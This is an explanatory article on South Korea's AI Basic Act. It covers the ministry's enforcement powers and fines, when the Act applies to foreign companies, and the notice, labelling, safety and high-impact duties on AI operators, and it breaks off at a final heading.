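# Enforcement, fines and foreign-company obligations under South Korea's AI Basic Act

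## The Act, the enforcement decree and the ministry that applies them

South Korea's AI Basic Act (Act No. 20676) has been in force since 22 January 2026. It is formally a "framework act" on developing artificial intelligence and creating a foundation for trust in it, and some English writers call it the AI Framework Act. It sets out how the state should support the country's AI industry and places duties on companies that supply AI, including foreign ones. The Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) administers and enforces it. The ministry can investigate a suspected violation, order the company to correct it and impose an administrative fine of up to 30 million won (roughly 20,000 US dollars), but it has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

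The Act took more than four years to write. The ministry gave the drafting to one of its agencies, and lawmakers introduced eleven bills in the 2020–2024 National Assembly, none of which became law. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) recounts that civic groups and the National Human Rights Commission objected, above all to a clause that would have allowed new AI first and regulated it later. The next Assembly dropped that clause, merged nineteen bills into one and passed the result on 26 December 2024. According to Choi's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*, the bill had overwhelming support from both sides, even though the vote came only weeks after President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law.

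The government promulgated the Act (formally published it as law) on 21 January 2025, giving companies a year to prepare. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives January 2025 as the date of passage in the introduction to its English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), but that is the date of promulgation. In April 2025 the lawmaker Hwang Jeonga proposed a bill to delay enforcement by three years, but the responsible committee did not support it.

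Most of the statute is about promoting AI. The contents list in the Korea Legislation Research Institute's English version (KLRI, 2026) has seventeen articles on matters such as training data, start-ups, data centres and the supply of AI professionals. Companies' main duties are in six articles, 31 to 36. The Washington think tank ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025) describes South Korea as the first country to combine a national AI strategy, an industrial policy and a regulatory framework in a single statute, and criticises the regulatory part as blunt.

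Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, reports that ministry officials informally described the regulatory part as a concession to progressive lawmakers, whose votes they needed to get a legal basis for promoting AI. This is the account of one participant, who advised the ministry in 2021 against following the European Union's model and later worked on proposals to amend the Act. The account fits the Act's text, which has lighter duties and much lower penalties than the EU's AI Act.

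Park also traces some of the Act's oddities to the ministry's history. The science ministry was formed by merging a science policy ministry with a telecommunications regulator, and AI policy went to the telecommunications side. Telecommunications law protects the customers of a service, which may help explain why the AI Basic Act mostly protects "users".

### Four layers of rules

The Act leaves many thresholds and procedures open, and three lower layers of rules fill them in.

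| Layer | Who makes it | Does it bind companies? | Can the science ministry change it alone? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Act | National Assembly | Yes | No |
| Enforcement decree | The President, after the Cabinet has considered the ministry's draft | Yes | No |
| Ministerial notification (*gosi*) | Science ministry | Generally yes, where the Act or decree delegates the matter to it | Yes |
| Guideline | Science ministry and its agencies | No | Yes |

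The safety duty in Article 32 of the Act requires companies to manage the risks of AI systems trained with more than a certain amount of computation, which the enforcement decree specifies. Article 32(3) directs the minister to set out in a notification how companies must carry out the duty and submit their results. A guideline explains what the ministry regards as good practice.

A notification can be weaker than it appears in the table. For high-impact AI, Article 34(2) lets the minister publish detailed measures and "recommend" that companies comply with them. The duty in Article 34(1) is binding, but as the Act is worded, a company could meet it in other ways.

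The ministry published a draft of the decree in November 2025 and took comments until 22 December. The President signed the final text, Presidential Decree No. 36053, on 21 January 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act*, 2026), one day before the Act took effect. The Presidential Council on National AI Strategy, which the Act provides for, complained in its action plan that developers should have had more time between the final rules and the start date.

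Five guidelines followed within days, covering how to decide whether an AI system is high-impact, what operators of such systems must do, transparency, safety and impact assessment. Park points out that they do not bind the courts. A company that follows them can expect to satisfy the ministry, since they set out the ministry's own reading of the law, but a judge could read the Act differently.

The ministry has done much of its work in the layers of rules below the Act. Park argues that it used them to change who bears the duties and whom the Act protects, without going back to the National Assembly. Only the Assembly can change the Act itself, and its members have been trying to. In *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, 안 (2026) counted nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August 2026. *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026) reports that on 6 November the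 strategy council settled on a general policy of amending the AI Basic Act and other existing laws before writing new ones.

### Operators, users and affected people

The duties fall on "AI business operators", which Article 2 divides into two kinds. An AI development business operator develops AI and provides it to others. An AI use business operator offers a product or service using AI that a developer has provided. Either can be a company, an individual or a public body.

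The lawyer 이 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] 우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야* gives the example of a company that connects another firm's language model to the customer-service chatbot in its online shop. That company is an operator because it offers customers a service that runs on AI. It would not become one merely because its staff used a chatbot to summarise internal documents. A company can also be both kinds at once. The Korean news site Bizhankook names OpenAI, Google and Naver as companies that develop models and also offer them directly to the public, and therefore bear the transparency duties themselves.

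A "user" is a person or company that receives an AI product or service. Someone who makes a picture with an image generator and posts it on a personal social media account is a user and has no labelling duty under the Act. The Act has a separate term, "affected person", for someone whose life, safety or basic rights an AI product or service seriously affects, even if that person was never a customer.

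The boundary between operator and user is contested. Park works through a hiring case:

- Company A develops a hiring tool.
- Company B resells it.
- Company C uses it to choose staff.
- D applies for a job at C.

On the ministry's reading A and B are operators, C is a user and D is an affected person. A and B therefore owe most of their duties to C, which is the company deciding D's future, and the Act gives D very little. (The exception is the impact assessment, which concerns people's basic rights in general. Companies only have to "endeavor" to carry one out.)

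Under the ministry's guideline on high-impact AI, a company is not an operator if it uses AI internally for its own business, or if it sells what the AI produced without supplying the AI itself. An advertising studio that sells a poster made with an image generator would therefore presumably be a user rather than an operator.

Park thinks this is a poor reading of the statute. The phrase "AI use business operator" more naturally describes C, which uses the AI, than B, which only passes it on. I doubt this matters much to a foreign model developer, which is an operator under either reading, but it does matter to a business like C that has relied on the guideline.

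Its definition may also change. In an action plan finalized in February 2026, the strategy council has instructed the ministry to amend the Act to protect the "affected person" instead of the "user", and to divide duties more clearly among developers, distributors and businesses that use AI.

### Generative, high-impact and high-performance AI

An operator's duties depend on the AI it supplies. Generative AI is an AI system that produces text, sound, images, video or other output by imitating the structure and characteristics of its input data.

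High-impact AI is an AI system that may seriously affect human life, physical safety or basic rights and that operates in an area listed in Article 2. In CSET's translation, the list includes energy, drinking water, nuclear facilities, health care, medical devices, transport, biometric analysis in criminal investigations, hiring, lending, decisions about public services and the assessment of school pupils. The decree can add other areas. A system must meet both conditions, so a film recommendation system is not high-impact, regardless of how many people use it.

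An AI system is high-performance if its training computation reaches 10²⁶ floating-point operations, it uses state-of-the-art technology, and its risks could broadly and seriously affect life, safety or basic rights. Article 32 of the Act includes only the computation criterion; the decree sets the threshold and adds the other two criteria. Park calls this category "frontier AI".

The categories overlap. A large chatbot model can be both generative and high-performance, and a hiring tool built on it may also be high-impact.

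It is unclear how much AI counts as high-impact in practice. The category is narrow under the ministry's guideline. In hiring, for example, it covers only fully automated systems. Officials have said that few current uses qualify apart from self-driving cars at Level 4 or above, which can drive without a human ready to take over. 이 is more cautious, advising any company whose AI makes or significantly influences decisions about people in lending, insurance, hiring or medicine to look closely at whether it is covered. This advice seems sensible because the Act refers to judgments with a significant impact on a person's rights and obligations and does not require full automation. An operator in doubt can ask the ministry for a formal confirmation under Article 33.

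### What an administrative fine is

Korean law has several kinds of money penalty, and English reports tend to call all of them "fines".

An administrative fine (*gwataeryo*) is a penalty that an agency imposes for breaching a regulatory duty. Under Korea's general statute on such fines, the agency first notifies the company and gives it a chance to respond. If the company objects within 60 days of receiving the fine, the fine loses its effect and a court decides the matter. The company is not prosecuted and does not get a criminal record.

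A criminal fine (*beolgeum*) is a punishment that a court imposes after a prosecution and conviction. The AI Basic Act separates criminal penalties, in Article 42, from administrative fines, in Article 43. Article 42 is aimed at people who leak or misuse secrets they learned in official work under the Act, so a company that fails to label its chatbot's output does not commit a crime under that article.

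Agencies also impose penalty surcharges (*gwajinggeum*), but the law often caps these at a percentage of revenue, so the maximum grows with the company. Korea's Personal Information Protection Act has surcharges of this type, but the AI Basic Act has none. For a company with revenue of 1 trillion won, a 1 percent surcharge would be 10 billion won, more than three hundred times the highest administrative fine available under the AI Basic Act.

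### The amendment of July 2026

The National Assembly amended the Act before it took effect, passing Act No. 21311 on 30 December 2025. The government promulgated the amendment on 20 January 2026. Some parts, including a reorganisation of the strategy council, applied from 22 January. The rest needed changes to the decree and came into force on 21 July 2026, according to the law firm Shin & Kim's bulletin *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026).

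The July changes mostly promote AI. Public bodies must now give priority consideration to AI products and services when buying, and a new scheme confirms which products qualify. That scheme is separate from the similarly named Article 33 procedure for confirming that an AI system is high-impact.

The amendment also created a category of "AI-vulnerable" people, defined as people who have difficulty using AI products and services, and requires the state to let them take part in policymaking. The draft decree that Shin & Kim summarised in May 2026 extended the category to jobseekers, women returning to work after a career break, farmers and fishers, and employees of small firms outside the capital region, on the ground that they have less access to expensive, powerful AI services. A new Article 17-2 covers support for the cost of using AI.

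The original enforcement decree and the duties on operators took effect on 22 January, but some outlets mistook the July date for the start of the whole regime. *韩国AI监管法规正式实施，AI产业迎来大考* (新浪网, 2026), a report reposted on the Chinese portal Sina, dated both the enforcement decree and the launch of Korea's AI regulation to 21 July.

The Cabinet approved a further amendment, on training data, on 13 October 2026. It is meant to open up more of the data created in government projects and to help developers find public and private datasets in one place (김, 2026, *정부사업으로 만든 AI 데이터 개방 확대…국무회의 통과*).

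## Which foreign companies the Act covers

Article 4(1) of the AI Basic Act extends the Act to conduct outside South Korea that affects the Korean market or users in Korea. A company can therefore have duties under the Act even if it has no office, servers or employees in the country.

Article 4 applies to a foreign company that affects either the Korean market or users. The Act defines "user" narrowly. If a foreign employer's software rejects a job applicant in Busan, for example, the applicant is an "affected person" but not a user, so Article 4 would apply to the employer only if its use of the software affected the Korean market.

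### What counts as an effect

The Act does not define "effect" or set a minimum size for one. The enforcement decree sets revenue and daily-user thresholds, but they only determine who must appoint a domestic representative.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*, which the Washington think tank wrote before the decree existed, interprets the rule broadly. It says a company should check whether the Act applies to it if it offers AI services to Korean users, if its algorithms make decisions about Korean people or businesses, or if its AI-driven analytics indirectly affect the Korean market. The word "indirectly" is the think tank's addition, as Article 4 refers simply to an effect.

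The Korean lawyer 이수경 (2026) writes in *국내대리인 역할은 무엇?* that the Act covers a foreign company if it offers its service through a Korean-language interface or earns revenue from users in Korea.

Korean competition law may offer some guidance, because it has a very similar rule for conduct abroad that affects the domestic market. In a 2014 case about price-fixing in air cargo, the Supreme Court limited that rule to effects that are direct, substantial and reasonably foreseeable. A court could apply the same limit to the AI Basic Act, which would exclude the more remote of the indirect effects the think tank describes. But Article 4 also covers effects on users, while the competition rule concerns only markets, so a court might need to adapt the limit.

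### The exclusion for defence and national security

Article 4(2) excludes AI that serves only national defence or national security. A foreign company that sells the same translation model to the Korean army and the public cannot use this exclusion for the public version.

It is less clear whether the Act covers the army's copy. The Future of Privacy Forum says the exclusion covers AI developed *and* deployed exclusively for these purposes, whereas a summary from NYCU, a university in Taiwan, says "developed *or* used". The copy stays within the Act if both conditions must hold, because the company developed the model for general sale, but it may fall outside the Act if one is enough.

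The decree also narrows the exclusion by specifying which defence and security tasks qualify, according to the Ministry of Science and ICT's November 2025 press release, *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*. Other rules may eventually cover the excluded systems. 김 reports that the Presidential Council on National AI Strategy plans separate legislation for defence and security AI.

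### Being covered, being an operator and needing a representative

The Act covers a company's conduct if it has an effect in Korea, but the main duties fall only on AI business operators. Article 36 also requires an operator to appoint a domestic representative, but only if it has no address or business office in Korea and either is large, by revenue or number of Korean users, or has already been fined for disobeying a ministry order.

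| Company | Does the Act apply? | Is the company an operator? | Must it appoint a representative? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start-up selling an image generator to 5,000 people in Korea, with no office there | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chatbot company with two million daily users in Korea and no office there | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same chatbot company after opening its own office in Seoul | Yes | Yes | No |
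| Foreign film studio that makes its special effects with AI and releases the film in Korea | Arguably | No | No |

The start-up has no representative because it is small, but it must still label its pictures because the Act's labelling rule applies to companies of any size.

The film studio's position follows from an example in the ministry's transparency guideline. *우리 회사는 AI를 '쓰는' 쪽 or '제공하는' 쪽* (이근우, 2026) explains the example by comparing the studio to a bakery, which is not in the oven business just because it bakes bread in an oven it bought. The studio likewise gives its audience a film, not AI. If it opened a chatbot in which fans could talk to the film's characters, it would become an operator because it would be giving them the AI itself.

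### Five test cases

The Act clearly covers a foreign chatbot with a Korean interface and paying Korean subscribers. The chatbot shows both of the signs 이수경 identifies, and the company is an operator because it offers AI directly to the public. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, the US government's guidance for exporters, advises American companies to assess their duties before launching in Korea and to prepare notices in Korean.

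It is less clear whether the Act covers an English-only service that some people in Korea happen to use. Article 4 does not require a company to aim its service at Korea, so on the wording alone a few Korean users might be enough. If some of them pay, the company also has revenue from Korea. Coverage is more doubtful for a free service that has no Korean advertising or customers and that a few hundred people in Korea find for themselves. Neither the Act nor the decree has a rule for this case, and a court that applied the test from competition law might well find the effect too slight. A popular service could not rely on that argument just because it is in English, since its effect on users in Korea would be hard to deny.

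When a Korean company's product uses a foreign company's model through an API (a connection that lets one company's software call another's), both companies are operators. Selling a Korean business access to the model presumably counts as affecting the Korean market.

The foreign company's duties depend on the type of AI. Chambers' *Recent Regulatory Trends in AI Industry* reports that the final transparency guideline makes the business that offers the AI product to users responsible for notices and labels, so the Korean company must provide them. The developer is responsible for the safety duties for high-performance AI. Both companies have duties if the product is high-impact AI.

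The Korean company can take on a developer's duties by changing the model. 이근우 thinks adding prompts and a search of company documents would probably not be enough, but training a general language model further on the company's own data to screen loans would be, because the original developer did not intend that use. However, Eichen (2026), writing for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, says that under the guidance, integrating a general-purpose model into a high-impact system is enough to make the integrator a developer. The foreign company presumably remains an operator for the model it originally supplied.

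A Korean customer may also need documents from its foreign supplier. Under Article 27 of the decree, a customer that has not significantly changed the system can rely on the developer's risk management, explanation and user-protection measures. However, the customer must be able to show that the developer took those measures, and the developer only has to "endeavour" to cooperate with requests for material. 이근우 therefore advises customers to secure access to this material by contract, which may be difficult for a small Korean company dealing with a large foreign developer. A bill introduced in July 2026 would also make developers, including foreign model suppliers, responsible for machine-readable labels.

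The Act's coverage is least clear for foreign developers that release downloadable model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model. For example, a foreign developer might post weights on a public website, and a Korean company might download them and run the model on its own servers. The developer earns no revenue from the Korean company and may not know it exists.

The developer is an operator only if posting weights counts as "providing" AI. Neither the Act nor the decree directly addresses this. The ordinary meaning of the word probably includes a free release, and the Act has no general exemption for open-source models. However, Park notes that an operator must be engaged in business related to the AI industry, so a university group that publishes a model purely for research has a reasonable argument that it is not an operator.

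The Korean company's position is clearer, because it becomes an operator once it offers customers a service that runs on the weights. Changing the model substantially can also make it responsible as a developer. For high-performance AI, Eichen's examples of substantial changes include retraining at least a third of the parameters and fine-tuning that alters the model's scope or risks. It remains unclear how the original developer would monitor safety incidents, as the Act requires for high-performance AI, when other companies run copies it cannot see or recall.

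A final case is a multinational that uses an AI tool only for its own staff in Seoul. *Understanding South Korea's New AI Law*, by the employment law firm Littler, warns that the Act's territorial scope may extend to centralised HR tools that affect Korean employees or applicants, even if the company hosts them abroad. But a company that bought its recruitment tool and uses it only internally is ordinarily a user, as 이근우 explains, so the operator's duties fall on whoever supplied the tool.

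The answer is less certain if the multinational built the tool itself. Article 23 of the decree exempts AI that an operator uses solely for internal business from the transparency duties. That exemption would be unnecessary if in-house use could never make a company an operator. A parent company that supplies its tool to a separately incorporated Korean subsidiary may also be providing AI to another company.

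*어디까지 고영향 AI인가* (김, 2026) reports a similar problem that the lawyer 강지원 raised at a seminar in November. A bank that develops its own AI to screen loans could argue that its customers receive a loan, not AI, so it has no duty to tell them about the AI. 강지원 wants clearer rules to prevent this argument, since applicants who do not know about the AI can hardly challenge its result. By contrast, *사내용 AI까지 규제?* (박, 2026) reports that the Federation of Korean Industries complained in October that AI for use only inside a company faces the same regulation as services for customers.

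### How the EU AI Act draws the line

The EU AI Act sets more specific conditions than an "effect". Article 2 covers providers, wherever they are based, that place an AI system or general-purpose model on the EU market or put a system into service there. It also covers deployers (organisations that use AI professionally) that are established or located in the EU.

The EU AI Act also covers providers and deployers outside the EU if people or companies in the EU use their AI system's output. This is meant to stop European companies from avoiding the law by sending work abroad. The EU Act's recitals, which explain its provisions, refer to output "intended" for use in the EU, which suggests that accidental use would not be enough.

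The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that the Korean Act may reach further than the EU AI Act because it can apply without anyone placing an AI system on the Korean market, which is a fair reading of Article 4 alone. But the EU's output rule also applies without a sale of the system, and the Korean Act places its duties on a narrower group of companies.

A foreign company could have duties under the EU AI Act but none under South Korea's AI Basic Act, despite the broad wording of its Article 4. For example, a recruitment firm in India might rank job candidates with its AI and email the ranking to a client. If the client is in Paris, the EU Act applies because the firm is a deployer whose output the client uses in the Union. If the client is in Seoul, the firm's work arguably affects the Korean market, but the firm is not an operator under the ministry's guideline because it sells only what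 its AI produced.

The EU requires providers from outside the Union to appoint a representative for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. It exempts some open-source models but, unlike Korea, sets no threshold for revenue or users, so a small foreign provider might need a representative in the EU but not in Korea.

### Jurisdiction without the means to compel

Legal authority alone does not give the ministry a practical way to make a foreign company obey. Officials can inspect an office in Seoul but need American consent to enter one in California. They can send a demand for documents abroad, but if the company ignores it, they may have nobody in Korea to question.

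Fines present the same difficulty. The ministry may be able to collect from assets in Korea, such as a bank account or money that Korean customers owe the company. If the company has none, the ministry would need help abroad, where courts traditionally refuse to collect another state's penalties.

The domestic representative, which 이수경 describes as filling this gap, fills only part of it because smaller companies need not appoint one. A larger company that refuses to appoint one risks another administrative fine, which is just as hard to collect if the company has no assets in Korea.

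Even an appointed representative may not help much. Under Korea's data protection law, foreign companies could name unrelated third parties as their representatives, which one lawmaker called "formal" compliance, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Since April 2025, that law has required foreign companies with a business unit in Korea to appoint that unit and supervise it properly.

Access to the Korean market gives the authorities more leverage. In February 2025 the data protection regulator announced a temporary suspension of new downloads of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek over possible breaches of data protection law. A company loses new users under such a suspension even if it has no staff or assets in Korea. The science ministry has less leverage under the AI Basic Act because its corrective orders go to the operator, not to app stores or internet providers. Where a foreign model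 runs inside a Korean product, the ministry can act indirectly by ordering the Korean company to correct its own violations. That company can then press its supplier or find another one.

A proposed law on protecting users of AI services would have its own rules on extraterritorial reach, domestic representatives and revenue-linked surcharges. 서 (2026) reports in *AI 이용자보호법 윤곽* that a research group working for Korea's media regulator presented the plan on 30 November. Larger penalties would matter to a company with revenue or assets in Korea, but would not make it easier to collect from one with neither.

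## What a foreign AI provider must do

A foreign provider's duties depend on the kind of AI it supplies and whether it deals directly with users. Google and OpenAI offer chatbots to people in South Korea and also sell Korean companies access to the underlying models, so either company can have different duties for the same model depending on how it is offered. Shin & Kim match the duties to the Act and the decree roughly as follows.

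| Duty | Act | Decree | AI it applies to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advance notice | Article 31(1) | Article 23 | Generative and high-impact |
| Labels on output | Article 31(2) and (3) | Article 23 | Generative, and any AI that produces realistic synthetic media |
| Safety | Article 32 | Article 24 | High-performance |
| Review of whether the AI is high-impact | Article 33 | Article 25 | All |
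| Safeguards and impact assessment | Articles 34 and 35 | Articles 27 and 28 | High-impact |

Where the categories overlap, the duties add up, as the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* points out.

### Telling users that a service runs on AI

Article 31(1) requires an operator to tell users in advance that a product or service runs on generative or high-impact AI. The operator can do this in its terms of service, in a contract, during sign-up or on the screen. A business with physical premises can post a notice where customers will see it before they use the service.

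OpenAI has to give the notice for ChatGPT, and Google has to give it for its Gemini app. If a Korean company offers a service built on their models, that company gives the notice.

The decree waives the notice where the use of AI is already apparent from the product's name, its exterior, the text on the screen or the output itself. An app with "AI chatbot" in its name probably needs no separate notice. The use of AI is less obvious when a search engine puts a generated summary above its ordinary results, so the provider would be wise to mark the summary.

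The scope of the separate exemption for internal work is uncertain. In *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, Eichen thinks the duty to notify covers services that use high-impact AI even if the customer doesn't deal with it directly. On that reading, a bank that screens loan applications with high-impact AI would have to tell the applicants.

### Labels on generated output

Article 31(2) requires an operator to indicate that generative AI produced an output. The decree allows a label that people can perceive, such as a logo in the corner of a picture or a spoken sentence at the start of a recording. It also allows a label that software can read, such as a digital watermark (a pattern hidden in the image or sound) or metadata (information stored in the file alongside the content).

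An operator does not have to use both human-readable and machine-readable labels, but if it relies on a machine-readable one, it must also tell the user at least once, in text or speech, that AI made the output. *South Korea Trends and Developments* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), however, says the output must be verifiable by both humans and machines.

조벼리 (2026), in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'*, reports companies' complaints that the extra notice makes invisible watermarks practically unusable. This seems overstated, at least for downloads. Under the ministry's guideline, providers should give the notice when the user downloads the file, so a line of text beside the download button should be enough, and the picture itself needs no visible mark.

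Where the label must go depends on whether the output stays inside the service. If it does, the operator can put the label in the interface, according to Shin & Kim's *인공지능 기본법과 콘텐츠 산업* (2026), which summarises the guideline. A chatbot can show a notice at the start of the conversation or a permanent logo. A voice assistant that the user calls up need not repeat the notice with every reply, and a writing tool need not mark each passage it drafts. A game can identify an AI-driven character in the character's name or when it first speaks.

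If users can download or share the output, the output itself must carry the label, even if the interface already shows one.

| Output that leaves the service | Label people can perceive | Label software can read |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text file | Line in the header | Metadata |
| Image | Logo | Watermark or metadata |
| Video | Logo on part of the screen, or a notice at the start | Watermark or metadata |
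| Audio | Spoken notice at the start | Audio watermark or metadata |

For computer code, a comment in the code or a line in the project description will do.

Suppose someone in Seoul asks ChatGPT for a poster of a cartoon fox. While the poster is displayed in ChatGPT, a notice in the interface is enough. When the user downloads it, OpenAI must either mark the file visibly or mark it invisibly and show a notice at the time of download.

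### Realistic synthetic media

Article 31(3) sets a stricter rule for artificial sounds, images and video that are difficult to distinguish from reality. The guideline calls these "deepfakes", but they need not imitate a real person. A convincing image of a street that does not exist would also qualify.

The operator must disclose the use of AI in a way that its main users can clearly recognise, taking into account their age and their physical and social circumstances. Under the guideline, generated video should carry a logo or similar mark throughout. For art and other creative works, the notice can appear at a different time from the main content, or the label can be invisible, so as not to spoil the audience's experience.

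Outside that exception, the guideline does not accept a machine-readable label for deepfakes. The decree is less strict, allowing methods that let users easily check the label by sight, by hearing or "using software". A provider could argue that a free watermark detector meets that description. The ministry might reject that argument, though a court would not have to follow the guideline.

The labelling duty does not apply to people who remove a label, and Shin & Kim note that the authorities have no legal basis to penalise a user who removes an operator's watermark. A bill to amend a separate law, the Network Act, would require people who post AI-generated material to label it.

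### Safety duties for the largest models

Article 32 concerns high-performance AI, for which the decree sets a threshold of 10²⁶ floating-point operations in total over a model's training. Some English summaries, including Eichen's, wrongly give the threshold as operations "per second", which measures a computer's speed. The threshold is ten times the level at which the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk.

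The Act requires the developer to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the AI system's life, and to set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. The developer must then submit the results to the minister. Most of the remaining detail comes from the ministry's guidance, which Eichen describes at length.

To assess risk, the developer looks for dangers such as bias, security weaknesses and possible misuse, using research, past incidents and red-team testing (deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave). It ranks each risk by factors such as severity and likelihood. The assessors should come from several disciplines and be independent of the development, business and marketing teams. They update the assessment every quarter and repeat it after a fix to confirm that the fix worked.

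Safety incidents include illegal output, leaks of personal information, major malfunctions and loss of control over the system, if they significantly affect life, safety or basic rights. The developer must report an incident to the ministry within 24 hours of learning of it. It must then report its initial response within seven days and the resolution within 15 days.

These deadlines probably bind developers less firmly than the Act does. The Act requires a system to monitor and respond to incidents, which is not the same as a duty to report each one. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) compared the legal texts of countries without a leading AI developer of their own. It found that Korea's most forceful rules on reporting serious AI incidents were in sector-specific instruments, not in an economy-wide law. A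 developer would still be unwise to miss the 24-hour deadline, since the ministry will use the guidance to judge the developer's incident-response system.

The developer must submit its documentation within three months of determining whether a system meets the criteria. If it later changes the system in a way that raises the risk, or discovers a new risk, it has one month to submit an update.

A ministerial notification could settle much of what a foreign AI provider must do. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes early drafts in which notifications specified what developers should document, when they should file it and how they should handle incidents. The ministry was consulting on a draft notification in August 2026, and it is unclear whether it has issued a final version.

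### Which models qualify

Developers rarely publish how much computation they use to train their models, so outsiders have to estimate it. Schwab and colleagues chose only jurisdictions, including South Korea, where, according to published estimates, no local developer had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations by 30 July 2026. France and Canada were borderline, but France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere were both below that threshold.

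By those estimates, Article 32 did not apply to any Korean developer last summer. The models most likely to be covered are the newest flagships from American companies such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. Outside estimates put xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, at several times the threshold.

Computation is only one of the three criteria. A model must also be state of the art, so it can presumably stop qualifying as newer models overtake it. Grok 4, for example, might have qualified at the start of 2026 and stopped qualifying since.

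South Korea's safety rules are at most the first from an individual country, since the EU's duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk have applied since August 2025. Korean officials presented the Korean rules as a world first, according to Jie (2026), in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. In the sample that Schwab and colleagues studied, only the EU and Korea had risk-assessment duties that were in force, bound AI providers and covered the whole economy.

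The Korean duties are also lighter than they may appear. Schwab and colleagues found that only the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models. Korea requires developers to assess risks but lets them choose the tests, and the red-team testing that Eichen mentions is guidance rather than a legal requirement.

*불 붙는 美 'AI 개발 감속론'* (윤현성, 2026) compares Article 32 with a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for outside evaluation and safety checks each time AI reaches a certain level of capability. Both add safety requirements as AI becomes more powerful. However, Article 32 is triggered by the amount of computation used, lets developers assess themselves and does not require the ministry's approval before release.

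### Deciding whether a system is high-impact

Article 33 requires every operator to check whether an AI system is high-impact before supplying it. Under the guidance, the operator should keep a written record of how it applied the two conditions, which are the area of use and the seriousness of the possible effect.

Whether a system is high-impact often depends on what people do with its output. According to Eichen, a system is generally not high-impact if someone with the proper authority actually reviews its output and makes the final decision. It is more likely to be high-impact if that person merely approves whatever it recommends. Other factors in the guidance are whether the decision greatly changes someone's rights and whether the harm can be undone. For medical devices, the result depends on their classification under the Digital Medical Products Act, not on human review.

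This is awkward for a foreign supplier of hiring software, which may have no way of telling whether its Korean customers study every score or barely glance at them. The lawyer 강지원 raised a related difficulty at the seminar 김 reported on, which is that someone has to work out how much an AI score influenced the employee who consulted it. 강지원 also thinks it is unclear whether the category includes setting insurance premiums, automated investing and personnel decisions after hiring.

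An operator that asks the ministry for confirmation submits documents such as an overview of the service. The ministry's answer is administrative guidance and does not bind a court.

Seoul Shinmun, a newspaper, reported in September that the ministry is revising the guideline to make the criteria more concrete. 선지원, a law professor at Hanyang University, told 조벼리 that this kind of rule belongs in the Act or a binding decree, so that companies can predict how it applies to them. That would especially help foreign companies, because they are less likely to know the ministry's informal views. But the ministry could then no longer correct a bad definition by itself.

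### Duties for high-impact AI

Article 34 requires operators of high-impact AI to take measures covering risk management, explanation, user protection, human oversight and records. They must keep the records for five years. They must also publish the main points of the first three measures, along with the name and contact details of the person who oversees the system, on their website or at their premises, but they can leave out trade secrets.

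The Ministry of Science and ICT's draft decree of November 2025 treated compliance with certain sector laws, such as the Digital Medical Products Act, as compliance with the matching duties under the AI Basic Act. A foreign maker of medical AI that complied with the sector law would therefore not have to meet those duties separately.

Article 35 requires operators only to make efforts to carry out an impact assessment, which identifies who might be harmed, which constitutional rights are at stake and how the operator could limit the harm. Foreign companies may have done most of this already, because the guidance lets them reuse a fundamental-rights assessment made under the EU AI Act. Companies also have a commercial reason to do the assessment, because public bodies must give priority consideration to assessed products.

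### How a developer and its Korean customer divide the work

The EU AI Act puts most duties for high-risk systems on the provider, while the Korean guidance divides them according to which company controls each stage of a system's life. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) warns that the two Korean types of operator do not correspond to the EU's "provider" and "deployer", so a foreign company cannot simply carry over its EU classification.

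For high-impact AI, Eichen sets out the division in detail. The main points are these:

| Duty | Developer | Company that offers the service |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk management | Deals with risks from design, data, training and testing | Deals with risks in actual use, including those that complaints reveal |
| Explanation | Documents how the system works, its limits and its training data | Gives users explanations and publishes how to request one |
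| User protection | Collects data lawfully and builds in error detection and an emergency stop | Tests the system in its real setting and lets users object or complain |
| Human oversight | Designs the controls and decides when a person should step in | Ensures that its staff can pause, restart or disable the system |
| Records | Keeps its own | Keeps its own |

In Eichen's reading, a company that relies on the developer's measures for the first three duties must build those measures into its own procedures and add whatever its own setting requires. The company remains responsible for human oversight and records in any case.

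If an American company sells a finished hiring tool through a Korean reseller, the American company has the developer's duties and the reseller has the duties in the last column. The reseller can meet many of its duties with the developer's paperwork.

According to Eichen, a Korean bank that builds a credit-scoring tool on OpenAI's general-purpose model also counts as a developer and so has both sets of duties, including giving an overview of the training data as far as is technically feasible. The bank can describe the data it added, but only OpenAI knows what went into the original model, and OpenAI has no firm duty to share that information.

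This arrangement favours foreign model developers, though their industry has also complained about how duties are divided. CCIA (2025), an American technology trade association, objected that the draft decree used the term "AI business operator" too broadly and did not clearly separate the duties of developers from those of companies that build AI into services. It also wanted "user" to mean only the person who ultimately receives the product, not a company that integrates the AI into its own service.

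정준화, a researcher at the National Assembly Research Service, told the November seminar that the Act does not adequately divide responsibility between developers and the companies that run AI services, or provide for compensating victims. He gave the example of a model that worked properly when the developer supplied it but became defective after later training or an update. He wants companies to keep records that would let investigators reconstruct an accident, particularly where an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) has taken many steps in a short time.

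### Who should label the output

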